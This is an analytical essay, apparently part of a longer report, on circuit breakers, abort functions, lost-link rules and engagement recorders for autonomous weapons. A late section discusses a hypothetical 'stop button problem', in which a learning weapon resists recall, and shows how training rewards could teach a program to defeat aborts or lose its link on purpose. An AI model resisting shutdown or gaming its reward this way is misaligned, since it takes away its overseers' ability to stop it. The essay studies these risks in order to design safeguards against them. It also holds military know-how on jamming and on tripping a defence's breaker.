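On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares lost almost 10 per cent in a few minutes. A mutual fund's program was selling futures contracts as fast as it could, and took 20 minutes to complete a sale that would normally take five hours. High-frequency traders' programs bought the contracts and resold them almost immediately, and the price collapsed, according to Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* (2015).

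Someone may have deliberately helped cause the crash. In April 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with using algorithms to manipulate the market, and a senior regulator said his conduct had contributed to the conditions for the crash. Scharre noted that the official explanation was still disputed, and thought the trader might have exploited the predictable behaviour of other programs, as a provocateur would exploit that of an automatic weapon.

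Writers soon applied the lesson to war. The Defense One essay described a scenario in which two countries' cyber defences automatically attack the source of any intrusion, so that one attempted data theft grows into a "flash war". *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* (2015), which Defense One published the same week, proposed "human circuit breakers" to halt an autonomous system that begins to fail.

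Later proposals differ on what should serve as the circuit breaker. Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, originally saw it as a person who approves each engagement, so that one mistake does not lead automatically to the next. In an interview with Rodriguez for the podcast 80,000 Hours, recorded in October 2025, he also considered weapons that fire without such approval. He wanted limits on how much harm they could do before "a human has to take some positive action for things to continue". Such limits are closer to a market circuit breaker, but each military would have to impose them on itself. Scharre had warned in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields lack the fail-safes of markets, and he still saw no good way to call a time-out in a war.

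*Preventing a flash war*, an essay from the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, makes the most ambitious proposal. It would measure escalation by factors such as growth in the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon. Treaties would require every military AI system to contain a circuit breaker tied to that measure. If fighting escalated too quickly, the breakers would pause or scale back offensive action on all sides, while surveillance continued so that commanders could see what was happening. The essay treats human supervision as less reliable than Scharre does, partly because investors made the 2010 crash worse by selling.

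The Arms Control Association, a Washington group, shares the worry but has not proposed a market-style breaker. Its journal article *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* cites trading algorithms as a warning about how autonomous weapons might interact. Its *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) recommends other measures, including talks between nuclear powers, rules requiring autonomous weapons to shut down when they lose contact with their controllers, and a "firebreak" between nuclear warning and launch systems. The firebreak would prevent an automatic launch by requiring a person to carry information from one system to the other, whereas a circuit breaker limits an exchange that has already begun.

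### How market breakers work

The United States adopted market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after the stock market crash of October 1987. An official report described them as a "time-out" in which traders could pause, evaluate and avoid panic, according to BloombergQuint's *Do ‘Circuit Breakers’ Calm Markets or Panic Them?*.

Under the current rules, described in *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, for another 15 minutes if it falls 13 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20 per cent. The 15-minute halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of trading.

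Single shares have their own breakers, which regulators introduced after the flash crash. Each share has a price band around its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. South Korea's market-wide breaker also has a delay, and trips only after the index has been down more than 8 per cent for over a minute, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). A weapon's breaker could use a similar rule to ignore momentary faults, though a minute might be too long in a fast exchange of fire.

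### Do they calm markets?

China had the worst experience with stock-market circuit breakers. It introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016, which halted trading on 4 and 7 January, and the authorities suspended it after four days. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and added to volatility.

One explanation is the "magnet effect", in which traders who expect a halt hurry to sell before it starts and so bring it closer. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) built a model in which volatility and trading rise sharply as the market nears the threshold, and found support for it in market data. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of shares and found a similar pull towards the shares' own price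 limits. On one measure, this pull was six times as strong when the index came within 3 per cent of the breaker's threshold.

The American trading halts of March 2020 seem to have worked better. The breaker, which had tripped only once before, in 1997, tripped four times in ten days as the pandemic spread. *Circuit Breakers and Market Quality*, published by the exchanges' trade body, reports that prices steadied after the halts and that traders held back beforehand, the opposite of a magnet effect. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found more volatility just after trading resumed, but also more buying of the hardest-hit shares. However, the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices fell faster as they approached the threshold, so the evidence from these four halts is inconclusive.

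A trading halt also does not remove the reason for selling. South Korea's stock market circuit breaker tripped on 28 July 2026 and again the next day, when investors were still selling technology shares, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026).

The magnet effect has a military equivalent, since a commander who expects automatic fire to stop soon has a reason to shoot as much as possible first. As a partial remedy, *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests triggering trading halts by volatility rather than at a fixed price. A weapon's breaker could likewise respond to how fast an exchange of fire is growing instead of to a fixed number of shots.

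### Where the comparison fails

A stock exchange can halt trading because every order passes through it. Two armies have no shared authority that could halt their fire, so each would have to install its own circuit breaker and trust the other to do the same.

Traders also see the same index at almost the same moment, whereas two armies would count the same exchange differently. One might count 12 launches while the other counts nine impacts, and a report from a damaged base might arrive an hour late. If both breakers trip at ten, only the first army will stop firing.

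A stock exchange can cancel a mistaken trade, but nobody can undo a strike that has landed, and most missiles in the air when a pause begins will land during it. If missiles take 20 minutes to arrive, some will still be in flight when a 15-minute pause ends, and each side may think the other has broken the pause. The pause has to last longer than the longest flight time, or both sides have to judge compliance by launches instead of impacts.

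A market halt stops everyone from trading, but a country that stops firing gives an advantage to an opponent who continues. In Defense One's cyber example, both countries would be better off if both stopped, but the first to stop would be exposed.

### A model of the exchange

Suppose each side automatically answers every strike it receives with 1.5 strikes on average. After one initial strike, the first response is 1.5 strikes, the second is 2.25, and the tenth is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If each response is *r* times the size of the one before, the total after *n* responses, including the initial strike, is

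(*r*ⁿ⁺¹ − 1) / (*r* − 1)

which comes to about 171 strikes after ten responses. If the initial strike was a misattributed attack by a third party, that party has fired once and the two rivals have fired 170 times at each other.

The table shows how a cap of five automatic responses changes the result. The effect depends on what the cap counts and whether both sides obey it.

| Rule | Last response | Total strikes | Duration at 10 seconds a response | Duration at 10 minutes a response |
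|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, ten responses | 58 | 171 | 1 min 40 s | 1 h 40 min |
| Five responses by each side | 58 | 171 | 1 min 40 s | 1 h 40 min |
| Five responses in total, both sides stop | 8 | 21 | 50 s | 50 min |
| Five in total, but only one side stops | 11 | 32 | 1 min | 1 h |
| Five in total, but both sides double each response because they expect the pause | 32 | 63 | 50 s | 50 min |

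A cap of five responses per side has no effect here, because the two sides take turns and it takes ten responses to use up both allowances. Counting both sides' fire together reduces the total from 171 strikes to 21. One side can count this way alone, but it then receives a last volley of about 11 strikes without replying automatically. The last row shows a military magnet effect, which undoes part of the benefit.

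It may be simpler to limit the size of each response. If each side answers with a fixed multiple of the fire it received, the exchange grows only if the two multiples, multiplied together, exceed one. Prices on Amazon escalated this way in 2011, when one bookseller's program charged 1.27059 times a rival's price and the rival's program charged 0.9983 times the first's. The prices rose by about 27 per cent each round, and a textbook about flies eventually exceeded $23.6 million, which would take about 52 rounds from a starting price of $100.

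The second bookseller always priced slightly below the first, but not by enough to stop the rise. Similarly, a country whose opponent answers each strike with one 1.5 times as large must reply with less than two-thirds of what it receives to stop the escalation. If it replies with 0.6 times what it receives, the exchange dies out after about 16 strikes in total, without an agreement or a pause. This also protects well against a baited overreaction, since a small attack can only draw a smaller reply.

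Real exchanges would not follow the model exactly, because launchers run out of ammunition, strikes destroy other launchers, and people notice. One very short exchange occurred in Iraq in 2003. A day after a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado, another Patriot's radar locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot fired on the radar and destroyed it. Nobody died, and the battery did not fire back. Scharre argued that the mistakes of that war did not multiply because people could stop the Patriots, and that a fully autonomous version might have shot down many more aircraft.

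### When flight time sets the pace

A breaker is most useful when decisions take up most of the time between one strike and the next. Suppose two armed drone boats are close enough for a shell to arrive in two seconds, and each takes one second to decide, so one of them can fire every three seconds. If a person took 60 seconds over each decision, the interval between shots would be 62 seconds, about 20 times as long. But for a missile with a 20-minute flight, the same delay would lengthen the interval by only 5 per cent.

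Scharre similarly said in the 80,000 Hours interview that he expected AI to leave the flight times of missiles and aircraft largely unchanged, so an exchange of long-range missiles might still take several hours. A conflict in cyberspace could unfold in minutes.

Flash war is probably not equally likely everywhere. A country under long-range missile attack usually has several minutes in which a person can decide how to respond. Responding faster helps only if the country would otherwise lose the weapons it needs to respond, or if an immediate strike would destroy launchers before they fire again. Supporters of automatic counterstrikes see the strongest case for them in those two situations, so a circuit breaker may still be worth having there.

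A fast exchange of automatic cyberattacks can also start a slower exchange of missiles. If the cyberattacks spread into a nuclear power's warning network, its leaders may mistake them for preparations for a first strike. A circuit breaker on the cyber defences would then do more good than one on the missiles.

### Possible designs

The simplest breaker is a limit on the number of automatic shots. It can be physical, since a launcher loaded with five missiles cannot fire a sixth. Scharre compared a loitering munition, which can hit at most one wrong target, with an autonomous drone that could keep hitting wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. A small magazine is harder to tamper with than a software limit. But 40 launchers with five missiles each can fire 200, so their commander also needs a shared limit. If the launchers may lose contact with one another, the commander can divide that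 limit among them beforehand.

A rate limit slows an exchange without ending it. If a response were allowed only every ten minutes, the exchange in the table would last more than an hour and a half instead of less than two minutes. People would then have time to intervene, if someone is watching. A limit on the total number of responses is safer because it does not depend on anyone noticing the exchange.

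Another type of circuit breaker trips when many weapons fire at once. Suppose each of 20 batteries, acting independently, fires by mistake in 1 per cent of hours. The chance that five or more do so in the same hour is about one in 730,000, so if that many fire, there is almost certainly a common cause. It may be a real attack, a software fault or an intruder. Scharre worried about this kind of shared failure because thousands of copies of a program might make the same mistake at the same moment, which thousands of people are unlikely to do. The breaker cannot distinguish a shared fault from a real attack, so tripping should start an investigation and suspend only the fire that can safely wait.

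A breaker can also trip when results do not match predictions. A real missile should produce debris if an interceptor hits it, and should usually explode on the ground if it is missed. If sensors detect debris or an explosion in 80 per cent of real engagements, the chance of detecting neither in three real engagements in a row is less than 1 per cent (0.2³). After three such results, the system should warn its crew that the missiles may be phantoms and suspend any automatic counterstrike. This would probably come too late to save interceptors fired in a single salvo, but it could prevent retaliation for an attack that never happened. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* describes a related mechanism that pauses targeting systems when they detect civilians or protected sites.

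Rivals could also agree on a joint pause, perhaps as part of a treaty limiting the number of automatic engagements. They would need to settle beforehand what starts the pause, how long it lasts and how each side would detect a violation. To reduce the risk of being exploited, either side could begin with a short pause in new launches and extend it only while the other also held back. Two minutes of silence would be informative if responses normally came ten seconds apart, but would show almost nothing if they came ten minutes apart.

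Many small breakers can interfere with one another. On one day in August 2015, single-security breakers halted trading in 327 exchange-traded funds more than 1,000 times, which BloombergQuint called unprecedented disruption. If each air-defence battery paused on its own, the attacker might find a gap that no commander knew about. Batteries should report each pause immediately, and their commander should be able to see all the pauses together.

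### Tripping the breaker on purpose

An enemy could use cheap drones or false signals to trip the breaker, then launch the real attack while the defence is paused. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law recognises a related danger, that an aggressor might reach its goals while staying below the threshold. It proposes a measure of escalation that includes subtler aggression and would let defenders respond proportionately. It accepts that defenders might still suffer short-term defeats, but few governments would agree to that if they might lose a city.

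A breaker should suspend automatic counterstrikes and leave interception running. Suppose an attacker has ten launchers with two missiles each, and the defence stops 90 per cent of missiles, so that two get through. Suspending counterstrikes would not change that number, though it would give the attacker time to reload, whereas suspending interception would let all 20 missiles through.

Suppose reloading takes 15 minutes and automatic counterstrikes would have destroyed half the launchers by then. With counterstrikes suspended, the second salvo has 20 missiles instead of 10, so on average two get through instead of one. This assumes that no officer orders a counterstrike in those 15 minutes, though officers still can, because the breaker suspends only automatic fire. One extra hit is serious, but accepting it is reasonable to avoid an automatic war with the wrong country.

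The reply is weaker when interceptors are scarce. Suppose the defence starts with 50 interceptors, uses one per missile and wastes 30 on the drones and false signals that trip the breaker. The first salvo uses the other 20, leaving none for the second, so the pause results in ten extra hits instead of one. A defender short of interceptors therefore needs officers who can confirm a counterstrike quickly, and should set the breaker to alert them before it trips.

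Interception cannot be entirely exempt from the circuit breaker, because commanders may have relaxed the firing rules for a heavy attack. A tripped breaker could restore the rule that a person must approve any shot at something that may have a crew. An attacker could trip the breaker to protect a cruise missile that flies like an airliner, but the operator could still approve a shot at it.

Deliberately tripping the breaker is much more useful to someone who is about to attack than to a third party that wants two others to fight, because it stops the automatic retaliation the third party is trying to cause. The third party would instead try to stay below the threshold, for example by staging one small attack every few hours. A breaker that counts only the last ten minutes would miss this, so it should also keep a count for the whole day.

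Keeping a circuit breaker's threshold secret would make it harder for an attacker to trip the breaker on purpose or to avoid tripping it, but rivals cannot coordinate a joint pause around a number that neither will reveal. A government could publish an upper limit and secretly set its own breaker lower. Automatic counterstrikes should stay suspended until an officer outside the affected unit has checked what tripped the breaker, because an attacker could exploit a restart on a known schedule, like the end of a 15-minute market halt.

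## Abort, self-deactivation and loiter-time limits

A circuit breaker suspends new automatic fire but has no effect on weapons already in the air. Most missiles reach their targets too soon for anyone to reconsider. A loitering munition may circle for hours, during which its operators may learn that somebody provoked the launch, but they can act on this only if the weapon can do something other than attack.

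### Ways to end an attack

An abort is an operator's order to break off an attack. A search timer makes the weapon stop searching for targets after a set period. Self-destruction blows the weapon up, while self-deactivation leaves it intact but inert. Some weapons can also fly back and land.

| Function | Link to an operator | Clock | Power | Where the weapon ends up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abort | Essential | Not needed | Enough to keep flying | Depends on what it does next |
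| Search timer | Not needed | Essential | Enough to keep flying | Depends on what it does next |
| Self-destruction | Not needed if a timer triggers it | Usually needed | Enough to set off the charge | In fragments, so it needs empty ground or sea below |
| Self-deactivation | Not needed | A draining battery can serve as one | None, since losing power is what disables it | Wherever it falls, with its explosive intact |
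| Return to base | Not needed if it can navigate alone | Not needed | Fuel for the journey home | A landing place away from people |

An armed aircraft is still in the air after an abort or a timeout, so the designer also has to decide where it will land, ditch or blow up. Saving fuel for the return flight shortens the search. A munition with 40 minutes of fuel, flying at 50 metres per second, needs about 13 minutes to reach an area 40 kilometres away. It can then search for 27 minutes if it doesn't have to return, but only 13 if it does.

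A timer should run on the weapon's own clock, because someone who can fake satellite navigation signals can also fake the time those signals carry. An ordinary quartz clock that drifts by 20 parts per million will be off by less than a second after nine hours.

### Rules for mines and torpedoes

Governments agreed on limits of this kind in 1907, in the eighth Hague Convention (text published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian). The convention forbids drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Moored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed.

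The rule for drifting mines is an early version of a lost-link timer. In a current of two knots, a mine drifts about 3.7 kilometres in an hour. A munition flying at 50 metres per second covers that distance in 74 seconds, and 180 kilometres in an hour. A designer who adapts the rule for such a munition should therefore limit how far it can travel after losing contact, and calculate the time limit from that distance.

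The convention was weak in practice because it applied only if every country in the war had joined, and countries whose mines didn't meet its rules only had to convert them as soon as possible. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a US Naval War College article, concludes that the convention covers only contact mines and has never strictly applied in any war, but has influenced customary law.

*Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), part of the UN convention on certain conventional weapons, limits how long anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft can stay active. Manufacturers must design them so that no more than 10 per cent fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

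Out of 1,000 mines, up to 100 may fail to destroy themselves by day 30, and one may still work on day 120. The back-up must therefore disable 99 of those 100, a failure rate of at most 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001). These are design limits, and an actual minefield can exceed them by chance. If each mine has exactly a 1-in-1,000 chance of still working, a field of 1,000 has about a one-in-four chance of containing two or more working mines.

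The calculation also assumes that the two mechanisms fail independently. Cold weather might slow both the self-destruct clock and the draining of the battery. If ten of the 100 failures had a cause that also made the back-up fail, about 11 mines would still work on day 120.

Under the protocol, a weapon self-deactivates when a part it cannot work without, such as a battery, is irreversibly exhausted. This principle suits other weapons too because it needs no command and no working software. The protocol also bans self-deactivating mines whose anti-handling device, which sets off the mine when someone tampers with it, can still work after the mine has stopped working. Deactivating any munition must likewise disable every way of setting it off.

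The limits are strict only for anti-personnel mines. Other scattered mines, such as those meant for vehicles, need these mechanisms only "to the extent feasible", and the protocol does not cover anti-ship mines at sea. A 30-day limit is meant to protect people who walk through the area later, and would not guard against a provocation, which could start a war on the first day.

### Munitions that can break off an attack

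Most manufacturers of loitering munitions advertise a two-way data link and an abort function, according to *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023). The accompanying *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023) gives details for 24 types.

| Munition | Time in the air | How it breaks off |
|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 300 (US) | 15 minutes | The operator aborts, for example if a civilian appears |
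| Switchblade 600 (US) | 40 minutes | The operator aborts and can then attack the same target or another |
| Hero-120 (Israel) | 60 minutes | After an abort it circles again, attacks again or flies to a recovery area |
| Harop (Israel) | 9 hours | The operator aborts over a two-way link |
| Harpy (Israel) | 9 hours | It breaks off by itself if the target radar shuts down, and resumes circling |

The Harpy's automatic abort does not protect against provocation. It triggers when the radar signal disappears, and someone trying to provoke an attack would keep the radar on. A later version, the Harpy NG, can attack a secondary target or ditch in a chosen area if it fails to find its target. Ditching is a much safer setting in a crisis, because a secondary target gives the weapon another chance to hit something after the reason for the launch has gone.

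Elbit Systems, which makes the SkyStriker, advertises that an operator can abort up to two seconds before impact. The operator has to notice the problem earlier than that. Suppose the video arrives half a second late, the operator takes a second to react, and the command takes a quarter of a second to reach the munition. The problem then has to be visible 3.75 seconds before impact, when a munition diving at 50 metres per second is still almost 190 metres away.

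Such a late abort can save a passer-by, but people will probably learn that an alarm was false by telephone or from another sensor, not from the munition's camera. At the same speed, the munition would take 20 minutes to reach a target 60 kilometres away. That would be long enough for a quick check with the base supposedly under attack, but Syria took hours to retract its false report of a missile attack in 2018.

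There is less evidence that these functions work than that they exist. AeroVironment's *Switchblade® 600* page lists an endurance of 40 minutes and a range of more than 40 kilometres, but these are the manufacturer's own figures. Watts and Bode relied heavily on such material, and had neither watched tests nor used the weapons. The manufacturer of Britain's Fire Shadow advertised that operators could divert it at the last moment, but British auditors later reported that officials had not sent it to Afghanistan for testing because it was not mature enough. The Ministry of Defence cancelled it at a loss of £95 million.

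### Finishing an attack without a link in Ukraine

An abort command cannot reach a weapon that has lost its link. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) describes both armies jamming each other's drones. Engineers have responded by building drones that rely less on the link.

Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that many Ukrainian drones now have a "target lock" (summarised by 24 Kanal, August 2026). The operator finds and marks a target, and the drone then tracks it and steers into it even if the link fails. The Hornet drone can lose its Starlink satellite connection when it dives steeply, so it needs this function even without jamming. A module called TFL-1 adds target lock to other drones.

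In the "Spiderweb" raid of June 2025, Ukraine used lorries to smuggle drones close to Russian air bases. According to 24 Kanal, drones that lost their signal continued along a programmed route and struck their assigned targets. An abort order sent after the signal was lost would not have reached them.

A person chooses the targets for these drones. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, likewise reported that people still flew the drones manually while neural networks recognised objects and steered the last stretch. This is still a considerable change from 2023, when Bode and Watts found references to AI in only two of the 24 munitions they studied.

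Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that some Russian drone designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, describes one such attack, after which Ukrainian investigators found object-recognition software in the wreckage. The software shows that the drone could recognise objects, but this alone does not establish whether somebody had picked the target beforehand.

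Jamming can also increase the danger to civilians from a weapon that keeps going. After drones struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026, presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov explained that the city has one system to jam satellite navigation and another to jam radio control. Drones with autonomous guidance still got through, and he said they hit Kyiv practically "at random", according to UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*. That day's attacks killed at least nine people.

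A more reliable link would preserve the operator's ability to abort an attack. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable emit no radio signal to jam. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that they now make up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) reports that Russia has put mesh networks, in which each drone can relay signals for the others, into long-range attack drones. Either kind of link could carry a recall order as easily as an order to attack. But cables snap and relays get shot down, so the weapon still needs a rule for what to do when it loses contact.

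### Stop or continue

A lost link raises the same problem as an unanswered request for confirmation. An enemy can use a jammer to defeat a weapon that stops when it loses its link, but nobody can recall a weapon that continues without one, even if a provocateur caused the launch.

Bode and Watts recommend limits on how long such weapons may operate and over what area. The two limits are related because a weapon that flies longer can search more ground. A munition flying at 50 metres per second with a camera that covers a strip 500 metres wide searches 1.5 square kilometres a minute. Suppose each 100 square kilometres contains, on average, one harmless object that the munition would mistake for its target. The chance of meeting at least one is about 14 per cent in ten minutes and 45 per cent in 40 minutes. In nine hours it is almost certain.

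A short timer makes the weapon less useful against a patient enemy. Air-defence crews who know that a Harpy is overhead may keep their radar off, which helps the attacker by leaving the defences blind. A ten-minute limit would reduce that effect from up to nine hours to ten minutes. A smaller search area avoids this drawback, since the munition can circle over one place for hours, but a mobile launcher can drive out of the area. As with any other geofence, the weapon must also be able to stay inside the area without satellite navigation.

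Restricting a munition to a pre-authorised target, such as one particular radar or parked bomber, greatly reduces the risk of hitting the wrong thing, but it does not help if the whole attack was a mistake. If a provocateur fakes a rocket launch and the operator marks a building at the supposed launch site, a munition that destroys exactly that building still does what the provocateur wanted.

Another option is to require fresh permission shortly before the attack, in a message that takes a fraction of a second. AeroVironment's chief executive has suggested that a future Switchblade could find a target itself and need only a brief burst of communication for the operator to confirm it. Such a burst is harder to jam than a continuous video link. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of getting through and the munition can try 20 times, at least one succeeds 88 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰).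 The figure would be much lower against a powerful jammer beside the target, because the attempts would all fail for the same reason. The munition could send its request before it gets that close.

| Rule after losing the link | How an enemy can defeat it | Protection if the launch was provoked |
|---|---|---|
| Stop searching after a short time | Hide until the time runs out | Some, if no target appears first |
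| Search only a small area | Leave the area | Some, if the area is empty |
| Attack only a pre-authorised target | Move or disguise the target | None |
| Attack only with fresh permission | Jam every attempt to ask | Strong, if the officer has learned of the mistake by then |

The right response to a lost link also depends on how far the attack has gone. In a war that is already under way, it seems reasonable to let a munition finish its attack if it loses the link in the last five seconds of a dive that an operator approved after watching the target. There is little chance of a useful abort by then, and stopping would let any target protect itself with a cheap jammer. If the munition loses contact on the way out or while searching, it should stop looking for targets, circle somewhere safe while it tries to reconnect, and land or ditch if that fails.

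A munition sent as a counterstrike in a crisis should need fresh permission to strike, even if its target was pre-authorised. An enemy may escape by jamming the signal, but the defender can send another munition later. Commanders will want to relax this rule once a war has plainly begun, and they can do so before launch.

### Could a learning system resist a stop command?

Colijn and Podar (2025) argue in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the weapon itself, and not only a broken link, could prevent an abort. They call this the "stop button problem", in which an AI system resists shutdown because it treats the order as interference with its mission. In their scenario, commanders try to recall an autonomous unit as a crisis calms down, but the unit keeps operating because its objective is to "defend at all costs".

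The scenario is hypothetical. Colijn and Podar support it with *Corrigibility* (2015), a theoretical paper by Soares and colleagues, and report no experiment in which a weapon resisted an order. Their argument therefore gives a reason to guard against the problem, but no estimate of how likely it is.

Training can teach a program to resist aborts even if the program has no fear of being switched off. Suppose engineers train a program in simulation and give it one point for each target it destroys and none for a mission that an operator aborts. If operators abort a tenth of the missions, a program that obeys loses a tenth of the points it could have earned. Training then favours any behaviour that makes aborts fail, if the program can produce it. Giving a point for obeying an abort removes this advantage, but if obeying earns more than a point, the program scores best by behaving badly enough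 to make operators abort.

The risk of a program blocking an abort depends on what the program controls. A neural network that only recognises vehicles in a video image cannot block an abort unless the designer routes the order through it. A program that plans the mission, manages the radio and decides which orders are valid could block one in several ways. The drones with target lock in Ukraine are much closer to the first kind, so a jammed link is the more pressing danger for them.

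A separate hardware cut-off resolves most of the objection for a single munition. It would consist of a small receiver and a switch on the wire that powers the fuze. Neither would be connected to the learning program, and software updates could not alter them. A valid stop signal opens the switch, and the warhead then cannot explode, whatever the program does. The receiver should accept only signals with a valid digital signature, because an enemy who could forge a stop signal could disarm every munition in the air.

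The cut-off still needs a link, and a program that steers the aircraft could lose the signal by banking so that the fuselage blocks the antenna. It could learn to do this simply because such turns happened to score well in training. A hardware timer guards against a lost link by cutting power to the fuze after a set number of minutes unless a signed message extends it. The timer has to be short because the program could still attack before it runs out. Even with its warhead disarmed, a 135-kilogram Harop is dangerous when it falls, so the designer still needs an empty place for it to come down.

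## Recording engagements and attributing provoked incidents

If a provoked weapon fires before anyone stops it, its owner has to explain the shot to governments that may be deciding whether to retaliate. An engagement recorder is a protected log of what the weapon sensed, what it decided, who approved the shot and when the weapon fired. The log helps only if outsiders can use it to reconstruct the shot and can check that nobody has altered it.

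### What to record

*Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) proposed that every robot carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, to store its sensor inputs, actions and internal state. *Autonomous Strike UAVs for Counterterrorism Missions* (2024) adapted the idea to armed drones, with a tamper-proof recorder that logs when and where each piece of sensor data originated and how the drone responded. A weapon that somebody may try to provoke needs a fuller record than these.

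| Record | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | Whether the signal looks like an echo from a real object |
| Tracks and their labels | Whether the computer confused two objects |
| Classifications and scores | Why the computer treated the object as a threat |
| Software version and settings | Which rules the weapon was following |
| Operators' displays, inputs and voices | What the crew saw, heard and ordered |
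| Time and position | Where everything was, and whether approval came before the shot |
| State of every safeguard | Whether the second sensor worked, and who had shortened a delay or lifted a boundary |

The scores and settings amount to the "target selection data and logic" that a US Senate panel also wants recorded, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

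Raw data are the most important record for exposing a false signal. A track is the computer's interpretation of those data, so a phantom missile's track may look perfect even if the echoes that produced it had the wrong shape or strength.

The software version matters because an investigator may want to rerun the recorded data through the same program. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, does not specify how to prove which version of a model was running. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering the exact state of each military system's model and tying the system's legal review to that state, though it leaves lethal weapons to a later paper.

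An explanation that the weapon's own software generates is poor evidence of why the weapon fired. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating failures in groups of AI agents, excludes the agents' accounts of their own behaviour when determining causes, because an agent that expects an investigation could give a misleading account.

Recorders overwrite old data, so the designer has to decide how much to keep. A flight recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours, and a car's may hold only 30 seconds. Thirty seconds would be too short for many provocations and for accidents like flight 752, where the launcher's crew had misaligned it well before the airliner took off. But a radar that produced 500 megabytes of raw data a second would fill 43 terabytes a day, so a reasonable compromise is to keep the last half hour, about 0.9 terabytes, and save it permanently whenever the weapon raises an alarm.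 Settings, tracks and operators' actions take up far less space, so the recorder can keep them for months.

### How to detect an altered record

A hash function turns a record of any length into a short fingerprint. In a hash chain, the recorder calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous entry's fingerprint, so changing one entry changes the fingerprints that follow.

Suppose a recorder stores an aircraft's height at three moments and computes a toy fingerprint for each. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the new height and keeps the last three digits. Somebody later changes the second height to 3,155 metres to make a climbing aircraft appear to have dived.

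| Entry | Height (m) | Calculation | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,412 | 0 × 7 + 3,412 = 3,412 | 412 | 412 |
| 2 | 3,655 | 412 × 7 + 3,655 = 6,539 | 539 | 039 |
| 3 | 3,871 | 539 × 7 + 3,871 = 7,644 | 644 | 144 |

If the forger leaves the old fingerprints in place, anyone who repeats the calculation will get 039 for the second entry instead of 539. A more careful forger will recalculate all the fingerprints, which makes the log consistent again but changes the last fingerprint from 644 to 144. An inspector can detect this only by comparing the last fingerprint with a copy of the original that the forger could not reach.

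Deleting the third entry is easier still, because the first two form a valid chain on their own. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a log for software that screens genetic designs, therefore recommends storing the latest fingerprint and the number of entries outside the log. It also warns that a chain cannot expose a rewrite by someone who controls both the log and the program that checks it.

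A record is easy to alter without changing the toy formula's result, since changing a height by exactly 1,000 metres leaves the last three digits the same. A real hash function such as SHA-256 produces a 32-byte fingerprint, and nobody has published a way to find two records that share one. A weapon could send a fingerprint every second even over a poor link, since this adds up to less than 3 megabytes a day. If an enemy jams the link, the owner could rewrite whatever the recorder stored since the last fingerprint got through.

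The owner's own defence ministry should not hold the fingerprints. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes the same point about Amazon's cloud logs, which do not help in a dispute with Amazon because trusting them requires trusting Amazon. A neutral country or an international body would be a more convincing holder, and several holders would be better than one.

None of this shows that the sensor's input was true. If a jammer creates a phantom missile, the recorder will faithfully record the false reading. A dishonest owner could also feed the recorder false data, or leave entries out before the recorder fingerprints them. The best check is to compare the record with data from another party's radar or camera, since a false record would match only if that party had joined in the deception or been fooled too.

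### The Vincennes recordings

The downing of Iran Air Flight 655 by the USS Vincennes shows how far a crew's account can differ from its own ship's data. The cruiser was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz on the morning of 3 July 1988 when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport Iran also used for fighters. The ship's radar detected the airliner at once, 47 nautical miles away. Seven minutes later the ship's missiles hit it, killing everyone aboard.

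Rear Admiral Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the crew's testimony with magnetic tapes of data from the ship's radar and computers. The table shows the crew's report after the engagement alongside the data from the tapes.

| | Crew's report | Recorded data |
|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | Military code that Iranian F-14s used | Civilian code throughout |
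| Height at about the time of launch | 7,800 feet, descending | 12,950 feet, climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots |
| Course | 185 degrees | 211 degrees |

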